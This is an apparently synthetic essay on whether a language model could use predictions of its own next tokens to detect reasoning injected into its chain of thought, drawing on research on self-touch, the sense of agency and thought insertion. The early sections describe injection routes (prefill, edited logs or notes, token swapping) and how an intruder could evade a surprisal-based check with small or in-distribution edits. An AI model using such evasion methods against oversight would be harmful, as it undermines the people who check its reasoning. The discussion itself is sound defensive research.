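# Predictive self-models as a defence against injected chain-of-thought

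## Injected reasoning and the idea of a predictive check

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out intermediate steps, called its chain of thought, before it answers. In these steps the model restates the problem, tries approaches and checks results, and its final answer draws on what it has written. Injected reasoning is a step that someone else has written into the chain or copied there from another conversation. The model continues from it as it would from a step of its own.

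One proposed defence borrows from neuroscience. According to a long-standing account, people tell their own movements from outside events because the brain predicts the result of each act and compares the prediction with what they sense. A match is a sign that the person caused the event. A language model with a predictive self-model, an internal forecast of its own next steps, could similarly flag steps that don't match it. *From Simulation to Enaction* (G. and Lindsey, 2026) makes a similar suggestion, that a model's sensitivity to words placed in its reply could become a defence against jailbreaks (attempts to get a model past its safety training) that rely on such words. Whether this can work depends on what a model has available to compare, and therefore on how it produces text.

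### How a model writes a step

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given a sequence of tokens, the network computes the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. A sampling procedure outside the network then picks the token. As *The Files are in the Computer* (2024), an analysis of copyright and generative AI, puts it, the network "does not output the next token to be generated". Beckers (2025), in *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models*, splits each step into two processes, computing the distribution and drawing from it. On a real machine, the draw uses a pseudo-random number generator, a deterministic program whose output looks random. The drawn token joins the end of the sequence, and the longer sequence goes back into the network. This repeats, usually until the model produces a special token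 that ends the text.

Operators can change how tokens are sampled with a setting called temperature. At a temperature of 1, the sampler follows the network's distribution exactly, and lower values favour the most likely tokens more strongly (*LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention*, 2026). The setting takes effect after the network finishes its computation.

Running this loop many times produces a chain of thought. The loop doesn't record where each token came from, so the network receives the same input whether the sampler drew a token or someone else typed it. Chat formats add markers that separate the user's turns from the assistant's, but these only label places in the text, so anything someone else writes into the assistant's turn is also labelled as the assistant's.

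### Where foreign steps can enter

The simplest entry point for injected reasoning is prefill, a documented feature of the programming interface to Anthropic's Claude models. *Create a Message*, the interface's reference page, describes conversations as stateless, meaning that with each request the caller supplies the earlier turns, including the assistant's, and the model writes the next one. If the last message is an unfinished assistant turn, the model continues from where it breaks off. Prefill is ordinarily used to constrain the form of an answer. In Anthropic's example, the caller sends a multiple-choice question about the Greek name for the Sun along with the start of the reply, up to an opening bracket, so the model is very likely to write a letter next.

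Statelessness also allows other edits to the model's context. If the caller's software stores the conversation, anything that can edit the stored log can edit what the model seems to have said or reasoned. An agent that works over many sessions may keep notes in a file, and another program may change them before the agent reads them back. A compromised server could swap tokens directly, after they are sampled and before the model reads them. Many edits are innocent, such as when developers shorten long histories into summaries (compaction) or insert reminders partway through a task.

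Providers have blocked some of these injection methods with measures outside the network. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, Claude 4.6 and later models reject a prefilled final turn. The interface returns Claude's reasoning encrypted and signed, and when the caller sends it back, the server uses the signature to verify that Claude generated it. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* describes a further check that the reasoning comes back with the same instructions, tools and messages that produced it. Anthropic introduced this check in 2026 to counter distillation, the unauthorised training of other models on Claude's output, but it also blocks one way of inserting reasoning into a context where it does not belong.

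A signature, where one exists, establishes authorship better than any guess from the text could. But it protects only what the server signed. A note in a file is unsigned, and so is reasoning from an openly downloadable model that somebody else runs. A check inside the model would have to cover those cases.

### The comparator and its four parts

Haggard (2026), in *Sense of Agency*, traces the neuroscientific idea to Hermann von Helmholtz, who asked why the world appears still when the eyes move, even though each movement sweeps the image across the retina. Helmholtz proposed that the brain uses the command to the eye muscles to predict this sweep and subtracts it before it reaches awareness. *Grounded world models in biological organisms and future embodied AI* (2026) notes that even relatively simple animals have circuits that do something similar.

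The modern comparator model has four parts: a command to the muscles, a copy of that command (the efference copy), a prediction, and a comparison. An internal model of the limb uses the copy to predict where the arm will go and how the movement will feel. This prediction is then compared with the actual sensation, and if the two cancel out, the person feels that the movement was their own. Experiments on self-touch have tested this cancelling directly. Fuller versions of the model begin with a goal, from which the brain works out the command. *Goals rather than predictions determine the sense of agency* describes this classical chain, though its title indicates disagreement with it.

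A transformer, the type of network behind current language models, has counterparts to three of the four.

| Part | In a moving person | In a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Command | The signal sent to the muscles | The token that the sampler draws, outside the network |
| Efference copy | A duplicate of that signal, sent to an internal model | None |
| Prediction | The expected course and feel of the movement | The distribution over next tokens, with traces in the key-value cache |
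| Comparison | Prediction set against sensation | Possible in later layers, which have both the arriving token and the cached traces |

The key-value cache stores the results of the network's processing of earlier tokens for use in processing later ones. The same tokens produce the same cache whether the network generated them or they came from another source, so the cache does not record whether the network wrote the text.

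Arnon, Bogdanov and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations on Autoregressive Token Generation via Sequential Sampling*, give this a precise form. They model generation as a chain of circuits, each of which reads all the tokens so far and emits the next. A circuit can pass private information, including its random choices, to the next circuit only through an explicit extra state, which is empty in a "stateless" sampler. In an example they take from earlier work by Wu, an ordinary program can easily print a large number followed by its prime factors, because it picks the primes, multiplies them, prints the product, and then prints the primes it has kept in memory. A stateless sampler keeps no record of the primes, so after printing the product it must factor it. An efference copy would be private information of this kind, a record passed forward that the draw at this position produced a particular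 token.

The order of events also differs. In a person, the command comes first and the prediction is derived from it, so the prediction concerns an act already under way. A language model computes its distribution before a token is sampled, so the distribution predicts the command rather than the command's consequences, and it usually leaves several possibilities open.

Artificial networks can learn to check their output against what they intended. Wu and Xiao (2026), in *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI*, trained pairs of small agents to cooperate by sending each other tokens. When the environment echoed each agent's message back to it, the agents developed a circuit that detected mismatches between the message they had intended to send and the one that came back. The circuit depended on the echo. A language model always gets the echo, because every token enters its context,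 but it holds no record of the message it intended to send.

### "You're absolutely right"

The 2025 blog post *How might LLMs detect injected tokens?* by kindgracekind describes a case in which Claude's reply would have begun "You're absolutely right about that!", but someone inserts "wrong" after "absolutely" in place of "right". Claude continues smoothly, telling the user that they are wrong to question themselves and are on the right track. The question is whether anything inside the model registered the swap.

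One way a model could notice injected reasoning is by detecting a change of speaker. Models learn to notice such changes because they help predict what comes next, for instance when a blog post is followed by readers' comments. A single odd word in mid-sentence provides little evidence of a new speaker, while a longer insertion in a different style, with misspellings and a hostile tone, provides much more. This method relies only on the text, so it works equally well on two human writers and doesn't require the model to know anything about itself. Haggard notes that people may similarly conclude "I did that" after the fact, by the same reasoning they would apply to anyone else's actions.

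The other way is to compare the token with cached predictions. At the position of "absolutely", the network's later layers already favoured "right", and the cache keeps a trace of that prediction. At the next position, the network processes "wrong" and can retrieve the trace, so a later layer has access to both the prediction and the token that contradicts it. This is the method that resembles a comparator. kindgracekind lists its weaknesses: the cache keeps only part of the information in the earlier states, the network receives no information from the sampling step, and if the prediction was spread over many tokens, an injected one may fit it too.

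Enough of the prediction apparently survives in the cache for a model to describe it after training. Geiping (2026), in *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models*, trained models to answer questions about their own processing at a given word, such as how uncertain the next-token prediction had been there, or which token had been the strongest candidate apart from the one that actually followed. Training succeeded on most types of question. This bears directly on "absolutely", where the strongest candidate apart from "wrong" would have been "right". But these models were answering questions about a named word, which is a different skill from raising an alarm unprompted.

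The two routes are hard to tell apart because a step in a foreign style will usually also be one the model did not predict. In a follow-up post, kindgracekind suggests changing the model's expectations while keeping the text the same, for example by generating a reply after some extra spaces and then removing the spaces. If detection gets worse, the model was probably relying partly on cached expectations. However, the network recomputes its predictions whenever it rereads the text, and removing a few spaces may hardly change them. Intervening on the network itself gives more direct evidence, and *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Claude consults activations from before its reply when it judges whether it meant a word.

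Even a perfect comparison with cached predictions can show only how likely the network was to write a token, not whether it did, because the network has access to the distribution but not to the sampler's draw. If the sampler draws "right" in one run and an intruder types "right" at the same spot in another, the network computes the same thing in both runs, apart from rounding errors, so nothing inside it can distinguish them. Rounding errors are unlikely to help. Geiping looked at cases where tiny numerical differences changed which of two nearly tied components handled a token, and the trained models could only guess which one had been used. An operator who had recorded the random seed could replay the draw and check, but that record is outside the network.

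### Surprisal and entropy

A numerical example illustrates the gap between the two questions. The surprisal of a token is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model assigned to it, measured in nats. Suppose that after "absolutely" the model assigns probability 0.9 to "right" and 0.1 to "wrong". Then "right" has a surprisal of 0.105 nats and "wrong" has 2.303. Entropy is the average surprisal over the possible tokens, weighted by their probabilities. Here it is 0.9 × 0.105 + 0.1 × 2.303, or about 0.325 nats. If "wrong" appears, its surprisal exceeds the entropy by nearly 2 nats, which looks like a useful warning sign.

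If an intruder inserts "wrong" every time and the check flags every "wrong", the check catches all the insertions. It also flags one genuine word in ten, because the model itself would write "wrong" that often. Balanced accuracy is 95%, the mean of the hit rate on altered items and the correct-rejection rate on unaltered ones. But chains of thought are long, and a thousand genuine positions like this one would set off about a hundred false alarms.

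If the model is evenly split between two words, each has a surprisal of 0.693 nats and the entropy is also 0.693, so surprisal cannot distinguish an inserted word from the model's own. If the intruder samples words from the model's own distribution, no detection rule can beat chance, which is 50%. Such an insertion is also fairly harmless, since it only does what the sampler would have done. The harder case is a model that takes a bad reasoning step one time in ten. An intruder can make it take that step every time, and each such step, on its own, is one the model might have written.

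Longer insertions provide more evidence for a check. G. and Lindsey point out that when a model samples text from its own distribution, average surprisal equals entropy, so over many tokens the excesses and shortfalls should roughly cancel. A long run of excess surprisal therefore suggests another source. However, at a temperature below 1, the model's own text is less surprising than the network's entropy implies. A more serious problem is that the predictions adapt to the inserted text. Once "wrong" is in the context, "to question yourself" is a fairly natural continuation, so the model scores the rest of the inserted step against predictions that the step has already influenced.

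### What to ask of any such check

The same questions apply to a person's sense of having moved an arm and to a model's assessment of a paragraph of reasoning. The first is what the system predicts, which might be the feel of a touch, the next token, the topic of a reply or the answer to a problem. A check that predicts the topic will miss a changed digit in a calculation, while one that predicts the next token may flag a harmless synonym.

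The check also depends on whether the prediction is protected from the intruder. In a transformer that reads from left to right, later text cannot alter the states cached for earlier text, so an insertion cannot affect predictions made before it, but it can affect those made afterwards. An intruder who also controls the earlier context, perhaps through an edited log, controls both the prediction and the text it is compared with.

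A mismatch may also register somewhere in a network, and even change what the model writes next, without the model being able to report that a step was not its own. A defence meant to warn someone fails if this happens.

The last question is how often the check is wrong, and in which direction. Haggard describes both kinds of error in people, who sometimes feel they did something they did not do, and sometimes do something without feeling responsible for it. The corresponding errors for a model are accepting a foreign step and disowning a genuine one. Disowning genuine steps is also harmful, because a model that rejects its own correct reasoning loses the benefit of that reasoning.

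## Touch and movement in people

If people recognise their own acts by comparing a predicted sensation with the actual one, a touch they give themselves should feel different from the same touch given by someone else. People in fact can't tickle themselves, and their own presses feel lighter to them than a machine's. Experiments since the late 1990s have measured this effect and traced it, with some dispute, to prediction. Other experiments have fooled people's sense of authorship, leading them to correct movements without knowing it, claim outcomes that someone else produced and defend choices they never made.

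### Self-tickling

People may find it hard to tickle themselves because moving dulls touch in general, because they attend to the moving hand and neglect the other one, or because they predict the specific sensation. *Spatio-temporal prediction modulates the perception of self-produced stimuli* (Blakemore, Frith and Wolpert, 1999) used two robots to separate the last explanation from the first two. Participants moved the arm of one robot with the left hand, and the second robot turned that movement into a stroke across the right palm. In the comparison condition, a robot produced the stroke without them. Participants consistently rated their own strokes as less tickly, less intense and less pleasant than the strokes they did not produce.

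The experimenters could also use the robots to weaken the link between the hand's movement and the stroke in steps. *The Cerebellum Contributes to Somatosensory Cortical Activity during Self-Produced Tactile Stimulation* (Blakemore, Wolpert and Frith, 1999) reports that a computer delayed the stroke by 0, 100, 200 or 300 milliseconds, or rotated its direction by 30, 60 or 90 degrees relative to the hand's movement. The tickle returned gradually, with ratings rising as the delay grew from 0 to 200 milliseconds and as the rotation grew from 0 to 90 degrees.

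The left hand made the same movement and the right palm received the same stroke in every condition. A general dulling of touch during movement would have affected all conditions equally, so the result suggests that the prediction is specific about time and direction. Blakemore and colleagues proposed that tickliness is proportional to the error between the predicted sensation and the actual one. Participants still produced the stroke themselves when it arrived 200 milliseconds late, but it felt more like a stroke made by someone else.

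The same group scanned the brains of six people to look for the source of the prediction. Each person lay in the scanner with a piece of foam on a rod against their left palm. In half-minute blocks, they stroked their palm with the foam, moved the rod with the foam out of reach, lay still while an experimenter stroked their palm, or rested. An area of the cortex that processes touch was less active when participants stroked themselves than when the experimenter did it. The cerebellum, which helps to coordinate movement, was less active during movements that produced a touch than during movements that did not. Blakemore and colleagues then found that cerebellar activity predicted activity in the touch areas when participants stroked themselves but not when the experimenter did, and concluded that the cerebellum supplies the prediction.

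Later scans support a role for the cerebellum but conflict on whether self-generated stimulation raises or lowers its activity. *The neural network of sensory attenuation* (2024), a meta-analysis of imaging experiments, found the right front part of the cerebellum more active for self-generated stimulation than for external stimulation. The behavioural finding doesn't depend on which result is right, but the neural mechanism is less settled than the first scans suggested.

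### Matching a force

Ratings of tickliness are subjective, and force is easier to measure. In *Two Eyes for an Eye*, Shergill, Bays and colleagues (2003) first had six pairs of people take turns pressing on each other's left index finger. A motor started each exchange with a push of 0.25 newtons, roughly the weight of 25 grams. The experimenters told each participant to return exactly the force just received, and neither participant knew the other's instructions. The force escalated in every pair, rising by an average of 38% per turn, and had grown by 3.2 newtons after eight turns.

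To find out why, Shergill and colleagues tested 12 more people individually. A motor pressed on the left index finger with between 0.5 and 2.75 newtons for three seconds, and the participant then reproduced that force on the same finger. Participants consistently pressed too hard when they used their right index finger, with only the force sensor between the two fingers. They came much closer to the original force when they used a joystick that controlled the motor. On a plot of reproduced force against original force, the line for direct presses was 49% steeper than the line for joystick presses and started 0.53 newtons higher. The researchers concluded that a force feels about half as strong when people generate it themselves.

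The joystick condition also shows that attenuation, the dulling of the sensation, is a limited sign of authorship. Participants knew they caused the force in both conditions, but only in direct pressing did it follow from their movement in the way a lifetime of touching things had taught them to expect. Attenuation therefore depends on whether the motor command predicts the sensation, so a person can cause a force through an unfamiliar device and still feel it at full strength.

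Valè, Tomić and colleagues (2025) revisited the task in *Divisive attenuation based on noisy sensorimotor predictions*, using data from 121 people and several older data sets. Among the 121 people, a direct press felt 38% weaker than the same force produced through a slider. In another data set, this attenuation increased with age, from 31% in young adults to 49% in older adults.

They also compared two models of the prediction. The brain might subtract a fixed amount from any self-made force, which requires only a rough expectation of being touched, or it might remove a fixed fraction, which requires predicting how strong the touch will be. The second model fitted better in every group. Direct presses varied more from trial to trial than slider presses did, even at the same average force, and in that model the extra spread comes from errors in the prediction. In the large sample, the attenuation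 of a single press varied around 38%, with a standard deviation of about 6 percentage points.

Valè and colleagues found evidence against the simpler explanation, suspected by some researchers, that the effort of pressing with one finger dulls touch in the other without any prediction. They used data from an apparatus that halved, preserved or doubled the force passed from the active finger to the passive one, so participants had to press much harder in some conditions than in others to produce the same force on the passive finger. Attenuation should have varied with effort if effort caused it, but the estimates for the three conditions were nearly identical.

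### Whether prediction dampens or sharpens

Dampening expected sensations is useful because it leaves more capacity for unexpected ones. But experiments on perception outside the study of movement often find that people detect faint or ambiguous things more readily when they expect them. According to the rival "sharpening" account, predictions from motor commands work like any other expectation and make the expected event clearer.

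Yon and Press (2017), in *Predicted Action Consequences Are Perceptually Facilitated Before Cancellation*, questioned the assumption that the brain subtracts the prediction from the start. Their results suggested that perception first favours the predicted outcome and suppresses it only later. In *Action Enhances Predicted Touch* (2022), Thomas and colleagues replicated the usual weakening of touch on the resting finger when the moving finger touched something at the same moment. When they removed the touch on the moving finger, participants felt the force on the resting finger as more intense. This suggests that self-touch feels weak because two fingers are touched at once, and that prediction makes touch feel stronger.

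*Action does not enhance but attenuates predicted touch* (2023) describes three experiments designed to settle the question, each with thirty new participants and an analysis plan registered in advance. A motor tapped the left index finger with 2 newtons, then again with between 1 and 3 newtons. Participants judged which tap was stronger, and the experimenters calculated how strong the second tap had to be to feel equal to the first. The experiments included a baseline in which participants kept both hands still.

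A right-hand movement that triggered the tap without making contact did not change how strong the tap felt compared with this baseline. The second experiment explained why Thomas and colleagues had found an enhancement. They had compared movement with trials in which participants prepared to move and then received a signal to hold back. Holding back made the tap feel weaker, so moving appeared to strengthen it.

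The third experiment tested whether prediction weakens touch even without contact. On 80% of trials, the right finger struck a sensor above the left finger. On the rest, the sensor had slid away without the participant's knowledge, so the right finger touched nothing, but the motor still tapped the left finger. The tap still felt weaker than at baseline, with an effect of 0.81 standard deviations, compared with 1.47 when the right finger made contact. Expecting to touch one's own finger was enough to weaken the touch, which is hard to explain as a side effect of two simultaneous touches. *Predictions of bimanual self-touch determine the temporal tuning of somatosensory perception* (2024) also identifies the prediction of self-touch as the main cause.

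The evidence now favours dampening for self-touch. Kilteni, Cullen and colleagues (2025) review similar suppression in people, monkeys and rodents, and describe it as precisely timed. The sharpening account may still hold for other senses or for the first moments after a movement.

The effect is reliable in groups but less so in individuals. In *The positive dimension of schizotypy is associated with a reduced attenuation*, an experiment on personality traits that resemble mild psychosis, 80 of 100 participants felt their own touch as weaker. A virtual-reality experiment in *The roles of vision and proprioception in spatial tuning of sensory attenuation* (2025) reproduced the effect in fifty people, but its size was only about 0.33 standard deviations. Anyone who used the felt strength of a single tap to judge whether the person who felt it had also caused it would often be wrong.

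### Corrections that people do not notice

Attenuation is an indirect measure, because participants in these experiments did not have to say who had caused the touch. When asked about their own movements, people can give surprisingly poor answers. *The case for the comparator model* (Carruthers, 2010) describes an experiment by Fourneret and Jeannerod (1998) in which participants moved a computer mouse from one point to another with their hand hidden, seeing only a line on a screen. On some trials, the computer rotated the line, so participants had to steer to one side to keep it straight.

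The participants succeeded on every trial, but in interviews afterwards they reported a distortion only if it had been 15 degrees or more. At 5 and 10 degrees, they had changed the direction of their hand and couldn't report that anything had been wrong. Farrer and colleagues found a similar threshold in 2003 with a different method. Their participants did better than chance at recognising distortions of 15 degrees or more and worse than chance at 10 degrees or less. In another of their experiments, participants saw a picture of their movement that was off by 25 degrees and accepted it as undistorted on 21.9% of trials.

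Critics of the comparator model took such results as evidence against it, because the participants felt in control even though what they saw did not match what their hand had done. Carruthers replies that the model requires the brain to use sensory feedback in a comparison, but does not require the person to be aware of the feedback. Participants corrected their movements accurately, so their motor system must have used the feedback.

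This saves the model, but it separates correcting errors from the feeling of agency, which the simple version treated as one. People corrected a 5-degree error, yet still felt in control with a 10-degree error. Carruthers accepts that the model needs changes to explain why some feedback, even conscious feedback, seems to play no part in the feeling of agency.

Errors in the opposite direction are rarer. Carruthers discusses two patients, I.W. and G.L., who lost the sense of touch and of limb position over most of the body after a viral infection. They must watch their limbs to control them, so they still receive sensory feedback through sight, although critics had cited them as people who feel agency without any. When G.L. saw a video of herself gesturing as she talked, she said she had not felt in control of those gestures at the time. If her report is accurate, she made purposeful movements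 without a sense of making them. This is one patient's recollection, and Carruthers calls for a more systematic comparison with healthy people.

Direct stimulation of the brain has produced both errors. *Sense of agency in health and disease* (Moore and Fletcher, 2012) describes an experiment by Desmurget and colleagues on seven patients undergoing brain surgery. Stimulation of the parietal cortex made patients feel an intention to move, and a stronger current made them report that they had moved when their muscles had been inactive. Strong stimulation of the premotor cortex moved their limbs, but they reported no movement. The patients could not see their bodies, so they could not use sight to correct these errors.

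### Outcomes and choices claimed in error

Healthy people can also claim someone else's act as their own. Wegner and Wheatley (1999) based an experiment on the children's game I spy. A participant and the experimenters' secret accomplice jointly moved a pointer over a picture of many small objects, stopping it about every half minute. On some trials, the accomplice forced the pointer to stop on a particular object, such as a swan, and the participant heard the word "swan" through headphones around the time of the stop.

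Participants rated the stop as more intended when the word came one or five seconds beforehand than when it came thirty seconds beforehand or one second afterwards. The average rating for forced stops was near the middle of the scale, so most participants did not claim the stop outright. But they took partial credit for a stop that another person had forced, apparently because a matching thought had come to mind shortly beforehand. According to Moore and Fletcher, later experiments replicated and extended this finding, and some showed that a well-timed thought can make people feel some control over another person's movements.

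The experimenters supplied both the thought and the outcome. Participants had an expectation and then saw an event that matched it, but they could not tell from the match that both came from outside.

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) demonstrated a different error, which they called choice blindness. They showed 120 people pairs of photographs of faces and asked which face was more attractive. After each choice, the experimenter handed over the chosen photograph, and on some trials the participant then had to explain the choice. In three of every fifteen trials, the experimenter used sleight of hand to hand over the rejected face instead. Participants noticed about 13% of the swaps at the time, and no more than 26% even when suspicions they expressed later were counted. Many explained why they preferred the face they had rejected, and some cited details found only in the photograph they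 were holding.

Choice blindness differs from the I-spy result because participants had actually made a choice. They could have compared the photograph with their memory of a decision made seconds earlier, but most either did not or did not trust the result. Moore and Fletcher suggest that the photograph outweighed a faint internal trace of the choice. If so, a stronger trace should make people harder to fool.

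So some of the sense of agency seems to arise after the event. Haggard describes an experiment that separates this reconstruction from prediction. People press a key and use a clock to judge when they pressed it. If the press causes a tone, they judge the press to have happened slightly later than it did. When tones usually follow, this shift also occurs on trials without a tone, so an expectation must be producing it. When tones are less likely, the shift occurs only on trials where the tone sounds, so in those cases an event after the press has changed how people experience the press.

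### Prediction as one cue among several

These findings led Synofzik, Vosgerau and Newen to propose a broader account in 2008, the multifactorial weighting model. They distinguish the feeling of agency, a vague sense of doing something, from the judgement of agency, the explicit belief that "I did that". The feeling comes from several indicators, which the brain weights according to the situation. The judgement adds beliefs about the circumstances, such as whether someone else present could have caused the event. The comparator may supply one of the indicators but does not determine the sense of agency alone.

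Moore and Fletcher offer a rule for the weights, borrowed from research on how people combine sight and touch. Each cue gives an estimate with some random error. The weight of a cue is its reliability, defined as one divided by its variance, as a share of the total reliability of all the cues:

weight of cue *i* = (1/σᵢ²) ÷ Σⱼ (1/σⱼ²)

Here σ is the standard deviation of a cue's error. Combining cues this way gives the least variable estimate, provided they concern the same thing.

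This example uses Fourneret and Jeannerod's task with made-up error sizes. Suppose the computer rotates the line by 10 degrees and the participant corrects fully, so the line on the screen points straight ahead, at 0 degrees, while the hand moves at 10 degrees. Suppose also that the standard deviation is 2 degrees for vision and 6 degrees for the felt direction of the hand. The variances are then 4 and 36, so vision is nine times as reliable and gets a weight of 0.9, against 0.1 for the hand. The combined estimate of the hand's direction is 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 10 = 1 degree. Its variance is 1 ÷ (1/4 + 1/36) = 3.6, which is a standard deviation of about 1.9 degrees. The hand therefore seems to be only 1 degree off course, which is too little for the participant to distinguish from noise.

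If poor lighting raised the visual standard deviation to 6 degrees, both weights would become 0.5 and the estimate would rise to 5 degrees. The participant would then rely more on the hand, although nothing about the hand had changed.

The same figures may explain why people notice larger distortions. The difference between the two cues has a standard deviation of √(4 + 36), or about 6.3 degrees. A distortion of 10 degrees is 1.6 times this standard deviation, and one of 15 degrees is 2.4 times. A person who became suspicious at twice the standard deviation would miss the 10-degree distortion and usually catch the 15-degree one.

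Moore and Fletcher use Bayes' rule to get from a direction to authorship. The probability that "I did it", given the cues, is proportional to how likely I thought it was beforehand, multiplied by the probability of each cue if I did it. Multiplying the cues assumes that their errors are independent, which Moore and Fletcher note will not always hold. A strong prior belief can outweigh the cues. In one experiment they cite, participants showed a stronger agency effect when they believed that they had caused an outcome than when they believed that another person had.

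Their best evidence comes from an experiment that varied whether participants moved voluntarily and whether they received a hint about the outcome in advance. The hint had more influence when the movement was not voluntary. This fits reliability weighting, in which the hint should count for more when the internal signal is weak. If cues simply added up, the hint would have had equal influence in both cases.

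Carruthers had already objected that the model of Synofzik and colleagues may be untestable. The comparator model would be false if, for instance, people had a sense of agency without any prediction, or if the comparison worked normally and no sense of agency followed. But if the weights in Synofzik and colleagues' model can change from case to case, almost any result fits it. When someone claims an outcome despite a mismatch, the explanation is that the outside cue had more weight, and when someone rejects the outcome, that the cue had less weight.

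Carruthers acknowledges that the comparator model needs a separate adjustment for each experiment that doesn't fit it, which leaves several versions and no principled way to choose among them. The weighting model accounts for those experiments more naturally. Carruthers still concludes that the comparator model has stronger support, because no result could refute the weighting model, so its agreement with the data is only weak evidence for it.

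The objection is strong when a theorist assigns the weights after seeing the result. It is weaker against Moore and Fletcher's rule, because experimenters could measure the reliability of each cue separately and calculate the weights before testing anyone's sense of agency. Researchers had already done this for judgements of an object's size and found that blurring the visual cue made people rely more on touch, as the formula predicted. Moore and Fletcher acknowledge that their evidence for agency is still indirect and recommend the same kind of experiment.

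### Inferring authorship from a match

A match between a prediction and an event shows that the event was expected. In self-touch, this is usually good evidence that the person caused the touch, because the motor command is private and a stranger would have to touch the right place in the right way within a fraction of a second. The I-spy experiment removed this protection by giving the participant the expectation. Similarly, a planted note can make a language model expect a conclusion by hinting at it before a later planted step states it.

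A check also has to tolerate some error because predictions are noisy, and an intruder can stay within that tolerance. Participants in Fourneret and Jeannerod's study accepted distortions of up to 10 degrees. A person's predictions also adapt. After about 500 taps with a constant lag of 100 milliseconds, the brain begins to expect the later touch and no longer treats the lag as an error. An intruder might therefore avoid detection by making many small changes instead of one large one, particularly if the system learns from each change it accepts.

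Haggard points out that when a prediction matches perfectly, the comparator's output is zero, and it is unclear how the absence of a signal could produce the positive experience of having done something. An engineered check has a related problem, because its alarm also stays silent if it is broken or if the comparison was never made. In either case, a system that treats every step as its own unless an alarm sounds will accept foreign steps.

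The participants who corrected for a rotated line responded to a mismatch they could not report, as language models sometimes do with inserted text. Asking for reasons doesn't solve this, because people in the choice-blindness experiment gave fluent reasons for choices they had not made. A model's ability to justify a step is therefore poor evidence that it wrote the step.

A stricter check would also wrongly reject more self-produced acts. Participants made the joystick presses and the delayed strokes themselves, but these felt more like outside events because they arrived by an unusual route. Reasoning that software has shortened or reformatted also reaches a model by an unusual route, so a stricter check could reject it even when the model produced it.

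Moore and Fletcher's formula would give nearly all the weight to a server's signature, if there is one, because the signature has almost no error. This would be true no matter how well a foreign step fitted the prediction.

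## Inserted thoughts in schizophrenia

People in the choice-blindness and I-spy experiments mistook something from outside for their own. Some people with schizophrenia make the opposite error and are convinced that somebody else put a thought in their mind. Psychiatrists call this thought insertion. It is the closest human parallel to injected reasoning, but with the error reversed, because the patient disowns a thought that their own brain produced.

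Langland-Hassan (2008), in *Fractured Phenomenologies*, quotes a patient who had thoughts such as "Kill God" and said of a man called Chris, "They are his thoughts." Another patient, while looking at a garden, felt the thoughts of the broadcaster Eamonn Andrews enter their mind, like pictures flashed onto a screen. Both patients accepted that the thoughts occurred in their minds and denied only that the thoughts were theirs.

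Hearing voices is a separate symptom, though it often occurs with thought insertion. Nayani and David surveyed 100 patients who heard voices, and 46 also reported inserted thoughts. Clinicians disagree about whether thought insertion is an experience or a belief. Langland-Hassan's *Thought Insertion as a Persecutory Delusion* compares two standard definitions. One requires the patient to experience foreign thoughts intruding, and the other only to believe that someone has inserted them. Humpston and Broome's *Delusional Beliefs and Thought Insertion* considers the same two possibilities. A failed comparator could explain an odd experience, but the belief that Chris is responsible needs further explanation.

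### The argument from movement to thought

Irwin Feinberg suggested in 1978 that the brain might monitor thinking in the way it monitors movement. In 1992, Chris Frith made this part of a general theory of schizophrenia, in which one fault explains inserted thoughts, voices and delusions of control (the conviction that someone else is moving one's body). Vicente (2014), in *The comparator account on thought insertion, alien voices and inner speech*, reconstructs the argument, which goes roughly as follows:

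1. Thinking is something people do, so an intention to think comes before the thought, as an intention to move comes before a movement.
2. The intention leads to a command, and a copy of the command goes to a forward model, which predicts the result.
3. The brain compares the thought with the prediction. If they match, the person feels that they are the one thinking.
4. In thought insertion, the forward model fails, so the thought does not match any prediction.
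5. The person feels that they did not produce the thought, and concludes that someone else did.

There is good evidence that prediction goes wrong when these patients move. Frith's 2005 review, *The neural basis of hallucinations and delusions*, reports that patients with delusions of control rate their own touch as just as intense as someone else's. They also make few of the corrections that healthy people make before any sensation of an error could have reached the brain. But some of their predictions work normally. In one experiment, patients drew circles while a computer distorted what they saw of the movement. They adjusted their hands as well as healthy people did, but were worse at noticing the distortion.

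The last step is weaker, as Frith acknowledges. Damage to the parietal cortex can also disrupt the prediction of movement, yet people with this damage don't believe that someone else is moving them. Patients with anarchic hand have a hand that grabs doorknobs or scribbles against their will, but they say that something is wrong with the hand and don't blame an outside force. Frith therefore added a second fault, an exaggerated tendency to perceive agency. A patient with both faults senses that someone is acting and that it isn't them, and concludes that it must be somebody else.

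### Objections to a comparator for thought

When someone raises an arm, the command goes to the muscles and the prediction is about the arm's position and feel. A judgement that it will rain has no obvious equivalent of the command or the prediction. Vicente calls this the "What is compared to what?" problem and considers it the account's most pressing problem. According to Vicente, Frith himself came to share this doubt by 2012, because having a thought involves neither movement through space nor sensation, and the comparator seems to need both.

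A related objection is that the account leads to a regress. If every thought requires an intention to think it, and an intention is itself a thought, then each intention requires another, without end. Replacing intentions with predictions does not obviously help. The philosopher Shaun Gallagher argued that consciously predicting that one will think "it will rain" is already thinking it. Someone can expect a touch without feeling it, but cannot spell out an expected thought without having it.

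John Campbell answered that the prediction is unconscious and keeps a train of thought on course. This would stop the regress, because an unconscious command need not be a thought. Gallagher replied that such a mechanism would be redundant, since people can keep their thoughts on course by consciously monitoring them. That reply is not decisive, because the brain predicts hand movements even when people consciously watch their hands.

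Gallagher also asked why such a check would have evolved, since nobody else can put a thought directly into a person's head. Knowing who moved your arm is useful because other people can move it. This objection does not apply to a language model, since people can and do write into its context.

The comparator account also has trouble explaining unbidden thoughts. A tune runs through someone's head, or a worry returns while they are trying to sleep. They did not intend the thought and may be trying to stop it, but they don't suspect it belongs to someone else. Langland-Hassan points out that even people with obsessive-compulsive disorder, whose unwanted thoughts can be severe and persistent, regard those thoughts as their own. A missing prediction is therefore not enough to make a thought seem foreign.

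Thought insertion usually comes in episodes, and Vicente notes that the inserted thoughts tend to be strange and are often threats or commands. This pattern is also hard to explain with a broken comparator, which should affect all thoughts alike, so that patients disown thoughts about buying bread as often as thoughts about killing God. Either the fault affects only certain thoughts, or the content of a thought contributes to the feeling that it is foreign.

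### Inner speech as a kind of movement

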